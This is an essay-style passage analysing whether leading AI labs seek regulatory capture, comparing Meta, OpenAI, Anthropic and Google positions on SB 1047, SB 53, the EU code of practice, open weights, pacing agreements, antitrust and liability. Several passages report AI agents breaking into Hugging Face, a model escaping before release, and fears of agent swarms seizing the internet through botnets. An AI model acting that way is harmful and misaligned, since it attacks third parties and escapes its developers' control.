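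The interviewees also described how companies had tried to weaken the EU's law. Some wanted a broad exemption for open-source models, and some wanted a higher computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Exemptions and thresholds also protect small firms from the $5 million bill. A threshold helps competition if it is low enough to cover the largest developers, but one set too high exempts them as well. Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral, the AI company he had co-founded. Mistral is best known for its open-weight models, so open developers seek favourable rules as well as closed ones.

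Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, but many were uneasy about its influence. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. In Europe, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

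The Information reported in 2023 that Generally Intelligent, itself an AI developer, had analyzed more than 1,400 submissions to the Biden administration on AI rules and concluded that companies were acting in their own interest.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, examined industry influence in 100 news articles, 75 of them Reuters reports from around the international AI summits. In 49 of the articles, it found arguments that served to justify regulatory capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Both are arguments for less regulation, whereas LeCun's theory is about firms that argue for more.

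The counts are rough. Two readers picked exactly the same methods of influence for only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their disagreements. Also, researchers already interested in capture had collected the other 25 articles. Birhane and colleagues don't claim to measure how much capture occurs, though they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

They also report that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to form a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Andreessen Horowitz is among the most outspoken critics of AI regulation. An OpenAI founder's support for the same campaign is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders are frightening the public into accepting strict rules.

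The risk LeCun describes is still real. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the industry does. All of this is true of AI. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, many of whom work for the dominant firms. But that gives every large developer a chance to shape the law, including those that want less regulation.

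### The same test for Meta

Meta had an interest in quieting talk of catastrophe before it released open models. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, inviting LeCun and other Facebook researchers for support. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI.

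By August 2026 Meta had created four political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) to fight state regulation of AI. Platformer, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026. That is less than 0.05% of what Meta expects to spend on capital projects that year, but more than three times the $20 million revenue of the company in the example above. Small developers can't buy influence on that scale, whether or not they share Meta's views.

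Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, and LeCun, for statements he made in 2023 while he still worked at Meta.

Platformer's Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, finds that the policies in Zuckerberg's August essay closely match Meta's commercial needs. Zuckerberg wants faster approval for data centres, which Meta is building, and fewer restrictions on training data, which would help Meta in lawsuits over its use of creative work. These interests don't make him wrong about openness, just as Anthropic's don't make Amodei wrong about danger. Meta's spending also doesn't prove that its arguments are insincere.

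The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, is a clearer example of self-interest on both sides. Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the practice, and Newton observes that this would let Meta benefit from the leading labs' innovations. Amodei wants to stop rivals from copying models on an industrial scale, and Anthropic has some of the models most worth copying. Each man can give a public-spirited reason for his position, but his position would also make his company more money.

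Amodei and Zuckerberg both want to keep advanced chips away from Chinese competitors, the position that comes closest to Stigler's control over entry. It is consistent with Amodei's fear of autocrats but fits less well with Zuckerberg's argument for giving everyone superintelligence. Zuckerberg treats falling behind China as a graver risk than the others, and that may be his whole reason. But Meta's open models also compete directly with Chinese ones, which would be weaker if their developers couldn't buy the best chips.

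## Which rules each developer supported or opposed

LeCun claims that the warning labs spread fear to get rules that hold back competitors. If he is right, those labs should have welcomed strict laws, especially ones that make it hard to publish model weights. Since 2024, they have had to take positions on several laws.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An earlier version also covered models of similar performance. The AI Alliance objected in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that nobody had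 defined the benchmarks for identifying such models.

The two limits work together. If N is the number of operations and p is the price of each, the law applies when

N > 10²⁶ and pN > $100 million.

When 10¹⁸ operations cost $1, a developer reaches the computing limit and the $100 million cost limit at the same point. If the price falls to 25 cents, the developer can use four times as many operations before the law applies. A fixed computing limit alone would have brought small firms under the law as computing got cheaper, and the cost limit would have prevented this. However, a model could have become dangerous while still costing too little for the law to cover it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing limit, but the cost limit would have risen only with inflation.

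Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish the protocol with secrets removed. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

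Critical harms included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime

The bill dealt with loss of control as well as misuse. It also included a version of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. Information from another model covered by the bill did not count as available elsewhere, so developers could not excuse each new release by pointing to the previous one.

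The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also sue for damages and ask a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred.

### How it treated open weights

The AI Alliance argued that the shutdown duty would severely penalise open-source developers, who cannot switch off other people's copies. In the final text, a "full shutdown" covers only training and the models the developer controls. Meta could have published a model and met this duty by shutting down its own copies.

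The harder question was who would be responsible for altered models. Someone who fine-tuned a published model would have become its legal developer only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. That is 30% of the computing needed to train the smallest model covered. Few users would do that, so the company that published the weights would nearly always have kept its duties, including taking reasonable care that altered copies, like the original, would not cause a critical harm.

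Read literally, the bill's definition of an altered copy excludes any fine-tune that costs $10 million or less, including the cheap retraining that people use to remove a model's refusals. A court might have read it more broadly, since the bill elsewhere required developers to assess the risk of users removing safeguards.

Reasonable care is a less demanding standard than automatic liability, so a company would not have had to pay for every crime committed with its model. But a closed developer can show care by monitoring customers and banning some of them, whereas an open developer has to take all its precautions before release. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that critics feared this would discourage companies like Meta from publishing weights. Start-ups that could not afford to train their own models would then lose the ones they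 built on. Wiener told an audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down.

Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford University, called the proposal "troubling" and said it "might protect the Big Tech". Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* notes that her institute receives some funding from technology companies, including Google and IBM. Her concern is reasonable, but the biggest technology companies did not think the bill would protect them.

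### Who wanted it

Meta objected to the bill in June 2024. Rob Sherman, one of its policy executives, wrote to Wiener that it would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He said that Meta shared Wiener's goal of safe development. Google also sent a letter of concern, ThePrint reports.

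On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote that they supported the goal of responsible AI but wanted changes to the bill "so that it does not harm the open-source community". The AI Alliance went further and called for a veto. IBM and Meta had launched it, so its view is not independent of Meta's.

Anthropic had told the legislature that it would support the bill if it was amended. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists among its requests that penalties apply only where a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division and a rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model. On 15 August a committee of the state Assembly amended the bill significantly. It removed the division and narrowed enforcement before harm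 occurs, but kept the rule on cloud customers.

Every one of those requests would have made the law less demanding, which is more consistent with a firm expecting to have to obey the law itself than with one trying to raise its rivals' costs.

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He liked the duty to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, since nothing then prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. He still thought the deadline for reporting incidents too short and the whistleblower protections too broad, and he worried about the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. He would have preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act in time, because he thought serious misuse might be possible in as little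 as one to three years.

Two details fit LeCun's theory better. Amodei said the required protocols were similar to those Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that the compliance burden was feasible "for companies like ours". The bill also let courts consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. The leading labs' practices could therefore have become the legal standard that newcomers had to match. Still, this would have affected only newcomers that spent at least $100 million on a single training run.

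OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day as Amodei's letter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve America's lead over rivals such as China, and that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. In its letter, OpenAI also cited members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

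OpenAI's preference for a national law may have been sincere, since one law would be simpler to follow than 50 state laws. But Congress had no comparable law ready, so the immediate result of defeating SB 1047 would be no binding rule. LeCun had accused Altman the previous year of trying to capture the industry through regulation, yet OpenAI, like Meta, opposed the most serious AI safety bill in the country.

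Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records the veto as pending in the Senate on the 29th. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any limit based on cost, and it is nearly the opposite of the complaint about small firms, because a law that met Newsom's objection would have covered more of them.

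### Europe's code of practice

The European Union published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while its safety chapter applies to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models who sign the code commit to assessing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, writing a safety framework, and reporting serious incidents.

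The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of open models with systemic risk have to consider what users might do to the model after release, as SB 1047 would also have required.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, although Google said publicly that the rules could slow Europe down. Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. Meta had accepted that catastrophic misuse was possible when it published its own framework on the subject five months earlier, but it objected to a European authority's version of the commitments.

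Three closed-model companies signed the code and Meta, the best-known American publisher of weights, refused, which looks like the pattern LeCun would predict. But signing put obligations on the signers, and refusing did not keep Meta's models off the European market. Mistral, which is known for open weights, also signed, so it evidently thought it could accept the terms.

### State laws and the attempt to block them

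After the veto, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, say how they apply it, and tell the state about the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

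SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to undergo audits, and it does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It applies to both open and closed models, and an open developer can comply by describing its precautions honestly. Open-source advocates therefore have little to fear from it, but a company can satisfy much of the law by publishing weak precautions and following them.

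Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the European code or a federal agreement as a substitute for the state's own rules. Meta called the bill a positive step after Newsom signed it. Anthropic's support fits the idea that companies favor laws that match what they already do, since it was already publishing much of what SB 53 requires. But Meta and OpenAI had published frameworks too, so the law gave Anthropic no great advantage over either.

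New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than California allows. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a national standard. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

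Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of the same Massachusetts bill. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, required the findings to be published, and let the state's attorney general sue for penalties. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed a version with none of those provisions a few weeks later, on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's version would cost small developers proportionately more than large ones unless the small ones were exempt, so it could raise rivals' costs. It would also let independent testers publicly contradict Anthropic's safety claims twice a year.

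The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House that March for federal rules that would override state ones. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban as too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard instead. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president's order can't repeal a state law by itself.

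A lab that wanted to burden its competitors with rules would have little reason to help stop the 50 states from making them. It might still support pre-emption if that came with a strict licensing system run by a federal agency it expected to influence. The 2025 ban would have removed state rules without creating any federal system to replace them.

### The open-weights letter

A year later the argument turned to Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had just come close enough to the leading American models to cause alarm, and officials in Washington were reportedly considering whether to stop American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia and Microsoft organised their July 2026 letter to prevent such restrictions.

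Its signers also wanted the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing, and to pay for shared datasets and testing tools. They asked it not to confuse distillation, which they called a widely used technique, with theft. On safety, they argued that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that open models let many more people find and fix faults. They wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

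That last phrase is the part of the letter that conflicts most with the warning labs' usual argument that a rule which waits for demonstrated harm will come too late to prevent the first engineered epidemic. However, the signers welcomed rigorous testing and objected to "premature" restrictions rather than to all restrictions, so a company could sign the letter and still support compulsory tests.

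The list had grown from 25 organisations to 235 when Willison (2026) published *Open letters about AI development*, and it passed 270 on 3 August. The later names on Microsoft's copy of the letter include EleutherAI, Amazon, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's signature is the surprising one, because on 22 July, two days before the letter appeared, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united in warning officials about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the same article that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness".

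OpenAI gave up very little by signing the letter, which doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it is committed to openness. But if OpenAI had been lobbying for a ban on open competitors, those competitors could have cited the signature against it.

### Amodei's reply

On 27 July, Amodei explained why Anthropic had not signed the letter. He agreed with much of it, including its claims about access, competition and customers' control. He did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where defence is much slower than attack.

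His ranking of the dangers surprised people who thought he opposed open source. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He wrote that whether anyone published the weights was irrelevant to this danger, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second concern was misuse and badly aligned models. He thought open weights could make these problems worse, but that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his goal.

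Amodei argued against restrictions that officials were considering and that would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His position directly answers LeCun's claim that Anthropic was lobbying to make open source illegal, though it is less impressive because he stated it only after several days of criticism. He also asked for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, both of which would slow the same competitors. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict open-weight models whose developers had not copied anyone.

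Third, he asked for compulsory safety tests on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In Anthropic's statement, he welcomed proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. US officials were already considering compulsory tests for the most advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Backs AI Safety Tests Over Blanket Ban*.

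### Would the same test keep open models out?

A test can apply the same rule to open and closed models and still block only the open ones. Suppose a regulator allows a release if the model gives useful help with no more than 5% of dangerous requests. One model helps with 60% of them without safeguards, but only 2% with refusal training and monitoring.

| Version of the model | Help with dangerous requests | Result |
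|---|---|---|
| Closed, with safeguards | 2% | Pass |
| Open, after a user removes the safeguards | 60% | Fail |
| Open, with dangerous material filtered out of training | 4% | Pass |

The closed developer has to guard the dangerous knowledge, while the open developer has to make sure the model never had it. The open developer's requirement could effectively ban open release of the most capable models, at least until developers learn to remove dangerous abilities reliably. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as one promising approach.

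The test may be easier to pass in biology than in cybersecurity. A model can be very useful to most people without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. But attackers and system owners use the same skill to find security holes, so filtering it out would make the model much less useful to defenders. A strict cybersecurity test would therefore leave defenders dependent on closed services, which failed to help Hugging Face when it turned to them in July.

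The first two versions in the table do pose different risks, so none of this makes the test unfair. But a closed lab would benefit if the regulator set the limit needlessly low.

Testing costs could also keep open developers out. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, accepts the security argument in principle but points out that a rich lab can absorb these costs more easily than a small open-source team. It calls an exemption below a capability threshold "the right structure", but doesn't want AI labs to set the threshold alone. SB 53's revenue limit spares every small firm from its heaviest duties, even one with a dangerous model, whereas a capability threshold would cover that model but leave the small firm to pay for testing. The government could solve most of this problem by paying for the tests.

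David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects more broadly to compulsory testing. Fortune (2026) reports that he calls it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences, and predicts long queues that would handicap the United States because China won't adopt the same rules. The delay would favour closed models if the regulator tested the biggest labs' models first, but not if every model waited equally long. With a two-month wait for all, an open model that trails by four months would still trail by four.

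The point about China is stronger. If an American open model fails the test while an equally capable Chinese one is available to download, attackers will use the Chinese model, and only the American developer will have lost anything. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks the Chinese government might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Until it does, a compulsory American test will restrain American developers who publish weights more than it will keep dangerous weights off the internet.

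### The positions compared

| Measure | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Opposed | Leaned in favour after amendments | Raised concerns |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Refused to sign | Signed | Signed | Signed, with misgivings |
| Federal override of state laws (2025) | Later funded campaigns against state rules | Asked for it | Opposed the ten-year ban | Asked for it |
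| SB 53 (2025) | Called it a positive step once signed | Asked for a substitute | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Open-weights letter (2026) | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

OpenAI's and Google's entries mostly contradict LeCun's theory. Both companies resisted SB 1047, wanted Washington to override the states, and signed the letter defending open weights. However, both accepted duties by signing the European code. Altman's 2023 call for licensing fit the theory, but OpenAI has since looked more like an ordinary large company trying to avoid strict local rules.

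Anthropic is the only developer whose overall record fits the theory that developers support regulation to keep competitors out, because it has repeatedly favoured more regulation than its rivals. Its record fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Amodei means what he says. Two of his choices are hard to explain as attempts to keep competitors out: he asked for a lighter SB 1047, and he argued against banning open models when a ban would have helped his company. His proposal for compulsory tests could still shut out the most capable open models. His motives will be clearer if an open model passes a demanding test and Anthropic has to decide whether to accept its release.

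## Is it fair for leading firms to set safety rules and the pace of development?

If Anthropic's opinion determined whether a competitor could publish a model, the competitor would have a fair complaint, even if that opinion were sincere and correct. Between July and November 2026, the leading developers asked for a say in how fast the whole industry moves, which is a broader power. They could be the wrong people to set that pace even if they are right about the danger.

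Four tests help to separate the issues:

- Voice: the people a rule affects, including competitors, customers and the public, have a say in making it.
- Proportion: the burden on each firm matches the risk that the firm creates.
- Conflicts of interest: the rule-makers disclose what they stand to gain, and somebody independent checks their judgement.
- Challenge: outsiders can see the reasons for a rule, contest it and get it changed.

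A rule that fails some of these tests may still be worth having in an emergency, but an emergency justifies a temporary rule better than a permanent one.

### What the labs know, and what they stand to gain

The best argument for letting the labs lead is that only they see the newest systems. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so no regulator could have written a rule for it. A company that builds something dangerous also has the first duty to control it.

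Lawmakers are also slow. After SB 1047 was introduced, California took almost two years to bring a narrower law into force. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is even roughly right, the labs' own rules may be the only ones in place by then.

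But a lab that judges its own product has a financial stake in the answer. At Meta, Alexandr Wang leads model development and can also approve deployment. A lab that helps write shared rules can also set the terms on which its rivals compete. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained commercial race is a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public, and he doesn't think the leading company should set the pace.

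These arguments are partly about different powers. A lab needs a much better justification for slowing everyone else than for slowing only itself, which requires nobody's permission and takes nothing from its competitors.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signers were asking for the ability to slow development and were not yet asking anyone to use it.

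Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but hoped the new controls would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment.

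The letter does fairly well on the four tests, mostly because its request is so limited. It leaves the decision to governments, and anyone can look up who signed and where they work. It is weak on voice because it represents only people at the companies building the technology. That would matter much more if the same people also designed the tools. Demis Hassabis has proposed an international standards body to set protocols for new models, and Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have endorsed the idea. Whether such a body would be fair depends largely on who sits on it.

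### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei went further and said that the industry must slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a badly aligned swarm might do with greater abilities. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
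2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the extra time on alignment. He doesn't want to halt training, and he says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

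Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, so competitors had little to object to, although Amodei also wanted governments to require them to follow. The second step caused most of the controversy.

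### Why competitors need permission to slow down together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without examining their effects. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow development could count as a restriction of output, and that a safety justification would be unlikely to save it if a court saw it as nothing more than that. The firm cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A court would view an agreement to fund safety research jointly very differently if each lab still set its own timetable.

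Amodei therefore wrote that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". How broad an exemption the labs wanted is unclear. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

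Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce antitrust law. He responded on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, Thomas reported for Reuters. Ferguson didn't name Anthropic. David Sacks was blunter: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

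Their suspicion is reasonable. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That reassures labs that fear being overtaken, but an ordinary cartel gives its members the same assurance. Training is very expensive, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts OpenAI's expected loss for the year at about $14 billion. If every lab trained less, each could save money without losing customers to the others, even if they wanted the slowdown for safety reasons.

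A complete exemption may also be unnecessary. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives the labs more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse", though they too want safety talks, under a different structure. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had raised the antitrust problem in June, after Anthropic floated a coordinated pause. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether joint safety work needed special protection.

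If officials grant a waiver, they could make it much fairer by limiting it to named training practices, setting an end date and publishing a record of the meetings. Open developers and small firms should attend those meetings, because the largest labs have no reason to represent them.

### Who would gain from a slower race?

The effect on those firms depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leading lab scores 100 on some measure of capability, an open developer scores 95, and both normally gain 15 points a year. The open developer is then four months behind, about the lag Epoch AI found for general ability in early 2026.

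| Rule | Leader after a year | Open developer after a year | Open developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 115 | 110 | 4 months behind |
| Everyone may gain 5 points a year | 105 | 100 | 12 months behind |
| Only the leader is held to 5 points a year | 105 | 110 | Ahead after 6 months |
| Nobody may go above 105 | 105 | 105 | Level after 8 months |

An equal speed limit sounds fair, but it triples the open developer's lag. The gap is still five points, and at the slower speed those five points take a year to cover. The rule also fails the test of proportion if it holds back a developer whose model can do nothing that the leader's couldn't do months ago. (An open model may be more dangerous than a closed one with the same score, because users can remove its safeguards, so the open developer can't claim that its lower score settles the matter.)

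A ceiling, by contrast, stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so it is hard to argue that it shields the leader from competition. The leaders would be least willing to accept a limit that bound only them, which helps explain why Amodei wants regulation to cover every leading American company, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. The numbers are simplified, since open developers learn from the leaders and would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did.

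Amodei (2026) made the proposal more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Speed limits that applied only to labs whose systems can do most of the research themselves would burden the firms creating the new risk, but not start-ups. If the limits capped everyone's progress, they would have the effect shown in the second row of the table.

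Late entrants also worry about the cost of compliance. Several bills apply only to firms with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such thresholds spare them that cost. Lawmakers should check with start-ups after a law takes effect to see whether the threshold has worked.

### When does liability reward safety?

Zuckerberg replied to Amodei on 15 September without naming him. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and can do so on its own. He said a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability", and he expected any lab that neglected alignment to fall behind its competitors.

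Liability has real advantages over a pact. It costs most for the firms that do most harm, it needs no meeting of competitors, and it lets victims challenge a lab in court. But its effect depends on how much a firm can pay. Suppose that a precaution reduces the chance of an accident by d, that the accident would do harm worth H, that the firm can pay at most A, and that a court will make it pay with probability q. The precaution is worth d × H to the public. To a firm that thinks only about money, it is worth

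q × d × (the smaller of H and A).

Suppose a firm worth $500 billion is certain to be held responsible for its accidents, and a delay costing $100 million would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The delay would reduce the firm's accident losses by $500 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the firm would delay, as Zuckerberg predicts.

Now suppose that the accident would do $10 trillion of damage and that the delay costs $20 billion. The delay is worth $100 billion to the public but only $5 billion to the firm, which can't lose more than the $500 billion it has, so the firm goes ahead without delaying. Compulsory insurance would help with middle-sized disasters, but it is doubtful that any insurer could pay for one this large, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

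Uncertainty about blame weakens liability even for smaller harms. If the firm in the first example had only a one in ten chance of having to pay, the delay would be worth only $50 million to it, less than the delay would cost. This is a particular problem for open-weight models. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, and a court may hold the attacker responsible instead of the developer. Liability is therefore likely to work least well for the powerful, widely distributed models that Zuckerberg wants, even though he relies on it most there.

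Liability can be expensive, even for Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit the year before it settled claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting the claims, weeks before Zuckerberg's post. But the settlement came long after children had started using the products, and compensation paid years later does little about a harm that nobody can reverse.

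In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. The state cited the Hugging Face attack, Asianet Newsable reports. The case is a good test of Zuckerberg's theory because California is asking a court to hold a lab responsible for a model that escaped before it went on sale.

Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. Amodei answered in November that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with a new safety law should not protect a company from being sued. He also argued that liability alone isn't enough. By the arithmetic above, he is right about catastrophes, and Zuckerberg is right about a great many smaller accidents.

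### When does competition punish caution?

Competition rewards safety when customers suffer the harm and can tell who caused it. A business whose AI agent deletes its files by mistake will switch to a competitor's. It has much less reason to switch if its agent works well and the harm falls on somebody else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Rivals can also gain from speed. Suppose that two labs share a market worth 10, so that each gets 5 if both take care. A lab that rushes while the other takes care wins 3 of the other's share. Each lab that rushes also causes accidents that cost both labs 2, perhaps by frightening away customers. The payoffs are then (A's first):

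| | B takes care | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A rushes | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

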